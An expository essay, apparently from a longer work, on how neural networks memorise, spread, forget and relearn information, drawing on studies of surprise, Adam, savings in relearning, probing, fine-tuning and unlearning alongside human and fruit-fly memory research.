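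Most developers use Adam, a refinement of gradient descent, or its close relative AdamW. Both divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that a gradient therefore has a large effect only if it is large relative to recent ones. For example, a weight takes steps of the same size whether its gradients are all 0.99 or all 0.10.

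With Adam, a single surprising example among ordinary ones can still change a weight more than an ordinary example does. Suppose a weight has been receiving gradients of 0.10 and then receives one of 0.99. If the newest squared gradient counts for one part in a thousand of Adam's running average, the surprising example contributes about 9.5 times as much to the next step as an ordinary one. If it counts for one part in twenty, the ratio falls to about 4, because the surprising gradient also raises the number that Adam divides by.

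Gradient clipping weakens the effect further. Many developers limit the overall size of each batch's gradient, and the software scales down the whole gradient when it exceeds that limit. If the gradient is four times the limit, clipping cuts the contribution of every example in the batch by three quarters, whether the example is surprising or ordinary.

Repetition can outweigh surprise. Ten encounters with a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.90 provide a combined push of nearly 1, about the same as one encounter with a token at 0.01. Zhang and Emami found that models memorised frequent sequences more readily than rare ones.

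Zhang and Emami also changed the push directly by mixing the usual loss with a "sharpened" one, which exaggerates the differences between scores before computing probabilities. They trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of the sharpened loss. Models trained with more of it answered more of their training questions correctly, while their accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. Zhang and Emami's formula suggests that sharpening puts the extra pressure on errors. In their main setting, if a correct token has a single rival, sharpening raises its push from 0.6 to about 9.8 when its probability is 0.4, but lowers its push from 0.4 to about 0.2 when its probability is 0.6. They explain the result differently, saying that the strongest updates go to examples that the model already predicts confidently. Given their formula, the experiment is better evidence that pushing harder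 on errors increases memorisation, at least for examples that the model sees repeatedly.

### How a surprising fact spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested how surprising text affects a model's other knowledge. They had a language model write a collection of 1,320 short texts, named Outlandish. Each text contains one of twelve keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts, through exaggerations and falsehoods, to words in random order. One text makes odd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

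In each run, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model and inserted one text into otherwise ordinary training, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as one about the usual colour of sand, and measured how much more probable the keyword had become. The priming score is the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before. The memorisation score is the same ratio for the keyword in its original text.

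After training on the hurricane text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. The keyword's probability in its text before training predicted the amount of priming better than seven other measurements, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The keyword spread into other sentences when this probability was below about 0.001, but spread very little when it was higher. The pattern held for three families of models, PaLM-2, Llama and Gemma. Three presentations of a text, twenty batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern. The keyword spread much less to sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt without changing the weights.

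A lower starting probability leaves more room for a high score, since a probability of 0.00001 can grow a hundred thousandfold and one of 0.90 can't grow by even an eighth. This can't explain differences in score among the 110 texts for each keyword, because they share the same test sentences, in which the keyword's starting probability is the same for all of them. It could explain differences in the memorisation score, because that score's starting probability comes from the text itself. A high memorisation score for a surprising text therefore doesn't show that the model learned it better than a predictable one.

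The size of a single push doesn't explain the threshold either, since it is almost the same at probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. The total change needed in the score is a better candidate. Sun and colleagues considered a version of this idea, that models spread surprising facts more because learning them takes a larger change in probability. Priming rose along with memorisation over the first five training steps in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

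The study found two ways to reduce the spread. One, the "stepping-stone" method, rewrites the text to introduce the surprising idea through intermediate steps, so that the keyword is less improbable when it appears. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. This is the best evidence that surprise causes the spread, although the rewriting also changed the wording. Other kinds of added text, such as simple rewrites or the logical consequences of the claim, reduced priming less.

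Sun and colleagues found the second remedy by accident. Researchers can often keep only the largest weight changes from a round of training and lose little, and here keeping the top 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. The team then did the reverse and discarded the largest 8%. In PaLM-2, median priming fell by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The other two models gave similar results. So a model can memorise a fact with little priming, and the largest weight changes seem to matter more for priming than for memorisation.

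### What memorised text has in common

Sun and colleagues measured their models just after training, so their results on spread don't show how long the effect lasts. Eichin and colleagues followed memorised text throughout pretraining, using saved copies of the Pythia models, an openly documented family. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They divided memorised sequences into "recited" ones, which occur more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" ones, which occur at most five times. They then compared the two groups with each other and with sequences of similar frequency that the model had not memorised.

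The method splits the effect of a training update on a sequence into three factors: the size of the update, how sensitive the model's loss on the sequence is to changes in the weights, and alignment. Alignment measures whether the update points in a direction that lowers that loss. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the update has no effect on the loss. With plain gradient descent and small steps, a sequence's own update would be almost perfectly aligned with it, but Adam rescales each weight separately, which changes the update's direction.

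The size of the updates did not distinguish memorised sequences from the others. Recited sequences had the smallest updates on average, perhaps partly because of memorisation itself, since a token the model already predicts well produces only a small update. Alignment separated the groups better. For most of training in the one-billion-weight model, the alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, around 0.25 for recollected ones and around 0.18 for those the model didn't memorise.

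Retention also depended on the rest of the training data. Updates from other text tended to undo the recited sequences, which suggests that the model retained them only because repetition kept restoring them. For recollected sequences, the effect of other text averaged around zero, so a few encounters could be enough. An example can therefore last because later training happens not to undo it, regardless of how surprising it was at first.

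Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 sequences of each kind. They simulated updates on saved copies of the models instead of recording the updates from the original training, and left out Adam's momentum, the part of each step that carries over from earlier gradients. Their models had at most 6.9 billion weights. The results give reason to doubt that the size of an update predicts retention, but they don't show what happens in the largest current models.

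The form of the training task also affects retention. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same facts using different exercises. The models retained 48% of the facts after answering questions or filling in blanks, but only 17% after translating and 20% after converting text into JSON, a structured data format. Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper engagement with the material, as a psychologist might with a student. A simpler explanation may be that a model translating a sentence can copy the fact from its input, so its error on the words that matter is small and its weights barely change. If that is right, an exercise that hides the answer should improve retention even if it requires no understanding.

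### Surprise as a gate on what to store

Some designers deliberately copy the human tendency to remember surprising events better. *Titans*, for example, has a separate memory network that continues to learn while the system is in use. According to *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026), a surprise term controls how this network updates. The term is the gradient of the network's loss on the associations it is storing.

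Mouchon built a simpler image classifier that stores a new example only if its surprise exceeds a threshold. The images showed 1,000 kinds of object, presented in 50 successive groups, and at the end Mouchon tested the system on the five oldest groups. It classified 84.2% of the test images correctly when it stored only surprising examples and 83.7% when it stored everything. Selective storage took half the space but did not noticeably improve retention.

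Most of the benefit came from replay, which meant repeatedly retraining the classifier on old and new stored examples together. Accuracy on the oldest groups was 83.5% with replay and 65.8% without it. When the system replayed only the five most recent groups, accuracy dropped to 41.2%. Surprise was useful here for choosing what to store, and replay kept what was stored from being lost. These are single runs with one image encoder, so small differences mean little.

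### Prediction error, importance and reward

The effect of surprise on human memory is the closest counterpart to how much an example changes a network's weights. Both grow with the gap between prediction and outcome, whether the outcome is good or bad. Networks have no counterpart to arousal, in which adrenaline and noradrenaline mark an event as mattering to the person. Cross-entropy measures only how badly the model predicted the text. A useless random string of characters therefore changes a language model's weights a lot, while a correct instruction to call an ambulance changes them very little if the model already predicts it well.

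Reward in reinforcement learning comes closer to marking importance. The model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. In the simplest version, the push on each token the model chose is (1 − p) times how far the answer's score was above or below average, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For two tokens with a probability of 0.5, one from an answer that scored a point above average and one from an answer that scored a point below, the pushes are +0.5 and −0.5. Ordinary training on the same answers would push both tokens up equally. But whoever designed the grading decides what counts as valuable, and a well-graded answer that the model already considered likely still changes the weights very little.

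Even in people, reward and memory are only loosely connected. Rouhani and colleagues report that the size of a reward surprise predicts how well people remember the picture shown with the reward, but whether the reward was better or worse than expected does not. Value does matter for the picture that announces the reward, which people remember better if it belongs to a category they have learned brings higher rewards. How quickly people revise their expectations is unrelated to how well they remember the event. A network can't separate the two in this way, because the same weight changes both revise its predictions and store the example.

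Surprise also seems to have opposite side effects in people and networks. A large prediction error tends to make the human brain store an event as a distinct memory instead of merging it with existing knowledge. If the surprise signals a lasting change, people have more trouble recalling the order of events on either side of it. In the Outlandish experiments, the more surprising a fact was, the more it leaked into sentences where it didn't belong.

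A developer could use the stepping-stone method to test whether surprise also makes a fact last longer in a network. They would teach one copy of a model the surprising version of a fact and another copy the gentler version, until both gave the keyword the same probability. They would then train both copies on the same unrelated text and record which lost the fact first. If surprise strengthens storage in networks, as arousal seems to in people, the copy that learned the surprising version should keep the fact longer. If Eichin and colleagues' results carry over, how long each copy keeps the fact will depend mainly on whether the later updates happen to work against it.

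## How to test whether a lost behaviour has left a trace

When a network stops producing a fact or a habit, we can't tell from its answers alone whether any trace remains. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, who often seem to have lost a memory completely. They have had a test for such traces since 1885, and researchers have recently applied it to networks.

### Ebbinghaus and the savings measure

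The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to know how much remains of something a person can no longer recite. His solution, which Ebbinghaus describes in *Memory* (1885), was to learn it again and see how much less work it took. Using himself as the subject, he learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each list twice without a mistake. He then waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days and relearned the lists to the same standard. Psychologists call the share of the work he saved "savings":

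savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

Ebbinghaus left the time he spent reciting out of the first learning time. If a set of lists then took 1,000 seconds to learn and 663 seconds to relearn, he had saved 33.7%, which was his average after 24 hours. He saved about half after an hour, about a quarter after six days, and a fifth after a month. These results come from 163 tests on one man, but Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from another person, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

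In *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, Murre and Chessa (2022) prove that savings can equal the fraction of a memory that remains. Suppose that each second of study adds the same amount of strength, and that a third of the strength is left a day later. Restoring the missing two thirds takes two thirds of the original study time, so the savings are one third, however strong the memory was at first. The result depends on learning at a steady rate, which networks usually don't do, because the updates to their weights shrink as they approach the right answer. If a network relearns something 14% faster, some of the original learning remains, but not necessarily 14% of it.

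Psychologists now rarely use the measure, partly because people get better at learning nonsense syllables in general. Someone who relearns a list quickly may just have had more practice with such lists. Ebbinghaus reduced this problem by practising for a long time before he started. An experimenter who works with networks has a better solution, which is to replace the first learning time with the time that a similar model takes to learn the material from nothing:

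savings = (steps for a naive model − steps for the model that forgot) ÷ steps for a naive model

Here "naive" means that the model has never learned the material in question.

### Adoptees who relearn the sounds of a lost language

Children adopted abroad early in life soon forget their birth language and usually have no memory of it as adults. Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, tested 29 such adults, born in Korea and raised speaking Dutch. Korean has three consonants where Dutch has a single voiceless "t", and the Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" differ only in which of the three comes first. Before training, the adoptees were as bad at telling these consonants apart as 29 Dutch people who had never learned Korean. The adoptees improved faster with training and could also apply the distinction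 to consonants the training had not included. Those who left Korea at three to five months old had as large an advantage as those who left at 17 months or later.

The same team, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), checked for other explanations in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*. They found that the adoptees recognised no more Korean childhood words than the controls did (46% against 48%). Both groups did equally well at judging whether two sounds from various languages were the same, so the adoptees weren't better listeners in general. The team also matched the groups on education, number of languages known and visits to Korea. Half of the controls were siblings or partners of adoptees, which makes it less likely that a special interest in Korea explains the difference.

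Tests that don't involve relearning have given mixed results. *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (2003) compared Korean adoptees in France with native French speakers. The adoptees did no better on tests of memory for Korean, and their brains didn't respond to Korean sentences any differently than to unknown languages. But Choi and colleagues cite a later study in which young people adopted from China as infants had to tell Chinese tones apart. Although they knew no Chinese, their brain activity resembled that of people who spoke both Chinese and French. The task may explain the difference, since listening to whole sentences is a poor test of someone who has kept only some sounds.

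Relearning tests can miss a trace too. In Choi and colleagues' study, the gap between the two groups opened mostly in the first half of a course that lasted less than two weeks. An earlier study of people who had been studying Korean for about two years found no difference between adoptees and their classmates, perhaps because the classmates had caught up by then. Age may matter as well. In *Preserved Implicit Knowledge of a Forgotten Childhood Language* (2009), English speakers under 40 who had heard Hindi or Zulu as children relearned some of that language's sound contrasts, but those over 40 did not. Young people without that exposure learned nothing from the same training.

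### Reminders that restore a memory in fruit flies

A reminder can sometimes restore a memory without any retraining. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026) exposed fruit flies to an odour for one minute while giving them electric shocks, and then to a second odour without shocks. The flies initially avoided the first odour, but 24 hours later they showed no sign of avoiding it. The researchers then put them back in the training chamber and presented the first odour two or three times without shocks. An hour later the flies avoided it again, and after three reminders they did so as strongly as they had at the start. Reminders worked even a week after training.

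Flies that had gone through the same procedure without shocks did not avoid the odour after three reminders, so the reminders alone did not teach the avoidance. The memory didn't come back if the reminders took place in the dark or in a chamber without the electric grid, though a change of temperature made no difference. An experimenter who had given the reminders only in the dark would have concluded that the memory was gone.

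A further experiment shows that restored behaviour can be misleading. When the researchers used the second, harmless odour as the reminder, trained flies began to avoid it, although it had never come with a shock. A new odour didn't have this effect. The false memory therefore depended on the earlier training but did not match what the flies had learned. Yang and colleagues argue that the flies' brains had kept silent traces of the whole episode, which the reminders could reassemble wrongly.

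A fly may learn something from a reminder, whereas a prompt doesn't change a network's weights, so it is safer to try many cues on a network. But an experimenter who retrains the network, even briefly, needs the same precautions as Yang and colleagues: a control that had the reminders without the original learning, and a check that the returning behaviour is the one the network was taught.

### Checking that the behaviour is gone

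The work on people and flies suggests an order for testing a network. The experimenter first confirms that the behaviour has gone, then looks for stored information, and then retrains the network to measure savings. At each stage, they compare the network with one that never learned the behaviour.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, followed nearly all of this procedure with speech-recognition models that went through an artificial version of international adoption. Each model has an encoder, which processes the sound in 12 layers, and a decoder, which turns the result into text. In their main example, the researchers trained models on German for 8,400 updates, after which the models got about 14% of the words wrong. They then switched the training abruptly to French. The learning rate stayed constant after an initial warm-up, so German couldn't have survived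 just because the later updates were smaller. In the end the models predicted 93.6% of French tokens correctly, compared with 93.7% for models that had learned only French.

By then the models' decoders produced French, so the researchers tested for German by connecting the changing encoder to the decoder of a model trained only on German. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%. The decoder also receives the preceding text, so it can often guess the next token without any sound. When the researchers shuffled the encoder's output so that it no longer matched the recording, accuracy was still 25.4%, so a score of about 25% on this test means that the German has gone.

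That decoder is only one way of getting German out of the encoder. It works with activations in roughly the form that the German-trained encoder used to produce, so it could fail because the form has changed, even if much of the information remains. A chatbot's answers also depend on the cue, so the experimenter should try several wordings and settings, including ones that resemble the original training, and record the probability of the right answer. That probability can be well above a naive model's even if it is never the most likely answer.

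Researchers should also test at several points during later training, because a single test could catch recall at its lowest and miss a recovery. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model facts about two sets of invented people and then trained it on facts about new people. Its recall of one of the old sets collapsed, partly recovered as the same training went on, and then slowly declined. The new training never included the old facts, so whatever came back must have survived the collapse.

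### Looking for stored information

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. The network's own weights stay frozen. Plantinga and colleagues trained probes to identify the speech sound at each moment of a German recording, using the activations of one encoder layer at a time. For all the models, the probes were most accurate in the middle layers, 5 to 8. In layers 1 to 4, the probes were more accurate for the models that had once learned German than for models that had learned only French.

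The French-only models are essential as a baseline because the probe is itself trained. Given enough German examples, it can learn to recognise German sounds from activations that merely describe the audio well, so it may score highly even on a model that never learned German. Only accuracy above that baseline can be evidence of a trace.

Another way to avoid the error is to keep the lost material out of the probe's training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language in which every symbol has several interchangeable spellings. They trained a model on all the spellings, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of them. They trained a probe to identify symbols from the spellings still in use and tested it on the abandoned ones. Because the probe wasn't trained on the abandoned spellings, it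 could succeed only if the model still represented each one in the same way as the symbol's other spellings. If a probe like this fails, though, the information may still be there in a different form.

Plantinga and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which needs no classifier. They played 500 German recordings to a model and calculated how similar one layer's activations were for every pair of recordings. They repeated this with a second model and measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed. The agreement falls when two recordings produce similar activations in one model but different ones in the other. The method compares only the relations between recordings, so it works even though the two models started from different random weights and represent the same sound with different numbers.

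Two speech models agree to some extent whatever languages they know, so the score needs reference points. Plantinga and colleagues used the agreement between German-only and French-only models as the lower limit and the agreement between two models of the same language as the upper limit. In layers 1 to 4, the models that had switched from German to French stayed closer to the German-only models than French-only models were. This trace shrank until about 15,000 training updates on French, then settled at 8.3% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%). The higher layers showed almost no trace.

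More early training didn't always leave a larger trace. In three of the four language switches the researchers examined, the trace roughly doubled as the first stage of training grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, then levelled off and began to decline.

### Separating a specific trace from general transfer

The trace in layers 1 to 4 might not be a trace of German, because a model that has learned any related language may represent sound in a way that also suits German. Plantinga and colleagues therefore trained control models on English, which is also a Germanic language, and then on French, without any German. These models scored 6.3% on the similarity measure, with an interval of 2.4% to 10.2% that overlaps heavily with the interval for the German-trained models. So most of the 8.3% could be general transfer, and the similarity analysis can't show that any of it is specific to German.

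The probes separated the two groups of models somewhat better. Across all six possible switches between English, French and German, the probes identified the sounds of the first language more accurately in models that had learned that language than in the controls. This held in the early and middle layers but not in the last four.

Relearning gave the clearest result. The researchers trained all the models on German and counted the steps each needed to predict 70% of the tokens correctly. The models that had once learned German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the English-then-French controls, which implies that the controls were less than 2% faster than the French-only models. Earlier training on a related language therefore explains little of the savings, though it could account for most of the score on the similarity measure.

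To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers swapped groups of encoder layers between models that had learned German and models that had not. They then briefly trained parts of the swapped layers on French so that they would fit their new models, and repeated the relearning test. Swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced the advantage most. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to the main text, the swap removed a significant fraction of it. Either way, the result links the early layers to the advantage. A probe or a similarity score cannot establish that link, because a layer can contain information that doesn't help the network relearn anything.

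Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the lasting effects of an early language need not come from a biologically timed period of learning in childhood, since their models have no such period. They don't rule out that biology also plays a part in people. The three languages are also fairly closely related, unlike Korean and Dutch.

### Testing a single fact

A speech model's knowledge of German is spread over thousands of words and sounds. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, asked whether savings can also be specific to a single fact. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, and taught them to copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each fact had eight possible answers. Zhou dropped any fact for which the model already favoured the right answer, used 384 to set up the method, and kept the other 192 for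 the final test.

A model might relearn such a fact faster just because it has seen the word "Myrorak" or "zoridium" before, or has practised answering questions about elements. To separate these possibilities, Zhou used different copies of the model to give each fact three histories.

| History | What the copy reads about Myrorak | What else it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Its element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code |
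| Control | Its registry code | Something else's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Its element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code |

The control copy was trained on both names, but never together. The wrong-answer copy was trained on the same question with a different answer. The histories rotated among the copies, so each fact could be compared with itself under different histories, and no history could end up with easier facts.

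Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained them on the correct answer for each old fact and measured how quickly the log-odds of that answer rose. The odds are the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the other seven answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. Zhou averaged the rises measured after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings score is the average rise in the learned copies minus the average rise in the control copies.

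The score was 0.177 nats, so the same retraining multiplied the odds by a factor about 1.19 times as large if the model had once learned the fact. The score was clearly positive in all three runs, which used different random seeds. The advantage was greatest after about two updates and had almost vanished by sixteen, so a later test would have missed it, as with the students who had been learning Korean for two years.

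Zhou also expressed the result as a number of updates. The model typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to bring the right answer to a probability of 0.9 for facts it had never seen. Having learned a fact before saved about 0.69 of an update compared with the control history, or about 18% of the updates needed for a never-seen fact. This figure is less certain than the savings score because the never-seen facts were different ones and Zhou had to interpolate between two and four updates.

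The wrong-answer copies had no advantage over the control copies, with a score of −0.002, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the savings. But the wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and cancelled out a benefit from practice. A copy that had practised the question without learning any particular answer would be a cleaner control.

### Incomplete forgetting and damaged models

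Zhou's copies had not fully forgotten the facts. Just before retraining, the learned copies still gave the right answer higher log-odds than the control copies did, by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, so their odds were about one and a half times as high. This gap is more than twice the savings score. An experimenter can detect such incomplete forgetting before any retraining by measuring probabilities and comparing them with a control.

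What the model can still recall can distort savings in either direction. Before the stream of new facts began, Zhou's score was −4.89, because the learned copies could already give the answers and had little room to improve. A count of updates has the opposite bias, since a fact that starts closer to the target probability needs fewer updates to reach it. Part of the 18% may therefore be a head start from what the model could still recall. Zhou adjusted the main score for the gap in starting performance in two ways, and it stayed positive in all three runs. One of the adjustments estimates the savings with no gap, which may mean extrapolating beyond the facts that Zhou measured.

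Zhou also tried to close the gap by training the copies on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. The gap shrank to about 0.09 nats, but only because both copies had stopped working and were now guessing. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen to about 1,900, which is as bad as picking the next token at random from 1,900 equally likely ones. Zhou therefore excluded them. If an experimenter tests only the lost behaviour, a damaged model can look just like one that has lost the behaviour but still works. The experimenter can tell them apart by also testing something the model should still be able to do, such as predicting ordinary text.

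A test also cannot realistically require a model that forgot a fact to behave identically to one that never learned it. Zhou planned to treat two copies as equivalent if the distance between their answer probabilities was below 0.03 on a standard scale, but no usable copy met this limit. Zhou then found that even copies with the same history, differing only in random seed, were about 0.04 apart. Researchers need to know how much copies ordinarily differ before they can call a remaining difference a sign of memory.

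### When a trace brings no savings

A network can also keep a trace and still relearn slowly. At various points in fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues retrained their model on the full artificial language to see how soon it would use the abandoned spellings again. The language has rules at four levels, somewhat as letters form words and words form phrases. For a long time after the model stopped using the abandoned spellings, it relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them.

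But relearning took longer the more the model had been fine-tuned, and the slowdown began while the probe could still identify the abandoned spellings almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had kept making those spellings less probable, and retraining first had to reverse that. At the lowest level, where a new network learns the rules within very few steps, the fine-tuned model was slower than the new one at every point. Luo and colleagues used only one random seed for this test, so the exact times may not replicate. Someone who measured only savings at that level would have concluded that the model had kept nothing, even though a probe could still read the old spellings from its activations.

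## Why a behaviour can vanish before the knowledge behind it

Training can suppress a behaviour while leaving the information behind it in the weights, or it can erase that information. Gradient descent only lowers the loss on the current examples, so any change to older knowledge is a side effect. Several experiments explain why suppression tends to come first and why some lost knowledge comes back without retraining.

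### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published a study of a small network that learned to add. As the blogger kingcnut explains in *How should a brain learn?*, the network started with the "ones" problems, such as 1+1, 1+2 and 2+1. The study became a standard reference for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that has learned one task and then trains only on another quickly loses the first. The two-key memory described earlier showed this on a small scale, when learning the second pair spoiled the answer to the first. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that networks can forget even when the training data stay the same.

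People seldom forget one set of sums when they learn another. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) argues that the brain avoids this forgetting by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reinstates it, mixed in with others, and each reinstatement changes the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, only a little. *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports on a modelling study in which inhibition aimed at particular dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their input, lets overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing existing memories.

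### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked inside small models to find out whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only keeps the model from using it. They trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, to count how often certain letters occur in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some runs, the fine-tuning strings always contained one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's only had to add one to that count.

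After such fine-tuning, the model did badly at counting a's. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, the units that make up a layer, it got better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. They had picked those neurons because deleting them would help the old task, so the test favoured finding an improvement. But deleting a few neurons is unlikely to teach a network to count, so most of the ability was probably there already. The researchers could also use a probe to read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a small, localised change, which they called a wrapper, to an ability that remains largely intact.

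The conclusion was strongest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate for models that had little training on counting b's during pretraining. The wrapper account therefore had an exception from the start, which involved larger weight changes.

Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short children's stories. They taught a model to include plot twists, fine-tuned it to leave them out, and then retrained it to put them back. The fairest comparison is between a model that still put twists in 12% of its stories after fine-tuning and a control that had never trained on twists but also produced them 12% of the time. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%, so the head start had gone.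 Some other fine-tuning methods left twists in up to 69% of stories, too many for a fair test of relearning.

### Erased rules that remain visible in the weights

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a two-layer network so simple that they could read its knowledge directly from its weights. The network learns a logical formula, such as "answer yes if inputs 1 to 4 are all true, or if inputs 5 to 8 are all true". Each group of inputs is a clause, and the first-layer weights show which inputs belong to which clause.

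The researchers removed one clause in three ways, adjusting each method so that the network no longer detected that clause but still detected the others. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the clause more strongly, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted how many it needed to detect the clause in 80% of cases.

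| Removal method | Distance from the original weight pattern | Retraining on the removed clause | Retraining on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 epochs | All runs failed |

The distance is 0 if two patterns of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on their overall size, so gradient ascent may have weakened the clause's weights while leaving the pattern almost unchanged. After either of the first two methods, the clause often came back during training that never included it.

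The clause could have returned by chance if its removal was so slight that any small disturbance undid it. To test this, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction in which retraining moved each clause's weights with the direction in which removal had moved them. On average, between 96% and 100% of the movement lay along the same line, compared with about 42% for a random movement in a clause of four inputs. Their measure doesn't distinguish moving back along the line from moving further away, but the clause's return suggests that most of the movement was back. They think the missing clause returns because it shares features with the others, so improving them also restores it.

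Distillation produced a different arrangement of weights. When the researchers retrained the student on all the clauses together, it still failed to learn the missing one within 60 epochs.

### An artificial language with deleted rules

Jain's and Kodama's groups examined models after training on the new task had ended. Luo and colleagues followed their models throughout fine-tuning, for up to ten million steps, using the artificial language with interchangeable spellings described earlier.

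Each text in this language starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, every symbol turns into a pair of lower-level symbols, so the finished text has 16. The language has 24 symbols at each level, and each symbol has six possible pairs, called its spellings. No two symbols share a spelling, so a model that knows the rules can work backwards from a text to its starting symbol. The rules allow about 11 trillion texts. For fine-tuning, the researchers deleted three of each symbol's six spellings, which leaves about 344 million texts. These texts all follow the old rules, and the training doesn't penalise the model for using a deleted spelling.

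They took three measurements throughout fine-tuning. The first was the share of deleted rules in the texts the model produced. The second was how much the model's activations changed when the researchers replaced a spelling in its input with a deleted spelling of the same symbol. The third was how well the model could predict a permitted ending after a passage written in deleted spellings.

The share of deleted rules quickly fell from about half to almost zero, first at the lowest level and last at the highest. Meanwhile, the activations for deleted and permitted spellings stayed nearly identical, and the model still made good use of passages in the old spellings. This similarity and the model's ability to use the old passages declined together, but only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, the model could interpret the deleted spellings but hardly ever produced them, even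 when prompts were full of them.

### Why suppression is fast and loss is slow

The time that fine-tuning takes to suppress a rule grows with the rule's level and with the number of spellings the researchers kept:

suppression time ∝ (spellings kept)^(level ÷ 2)

A higher-level rule affects the next symbol only through the rules below it. With three spellings kept, a level-1 rule can lead to the next symbol along three paths, and a level-4 rule along 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The paths lead to different symbols, so their effects partly cancel, and the remaining signal shrinks with the square root of the number of paths. Gradient descent takes longer to act on a weaker signal.

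| Level of the rule | Paths | Strength of the signal | Suppression time compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.11 | 5.2 |

Strictly, this argument holds only for level 1, because it treats the model's internal features as fixed. When Luo and colleagues simulated a model with fixed features, it suppressed the higher-level rules more slowly than the real one did. They say the formula's success at those levels is still unexplained.

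The later loss of the representations has another cause, which the researchers identified by changing the learning rate. Because Adam rescales the gradients, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. The weight's distance from its starting value grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all go the same way, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random, because the steps then mostly cancel.

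Suppose a weight has to move by 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.0001. The weight gets there in 100 steps if they all go in the same direction, but typically needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 if their directions are random. Halving the learning rate raises these figures to 200 and 40,000, so it should double the time a consistent push takes and quadruple the time random drift takes.

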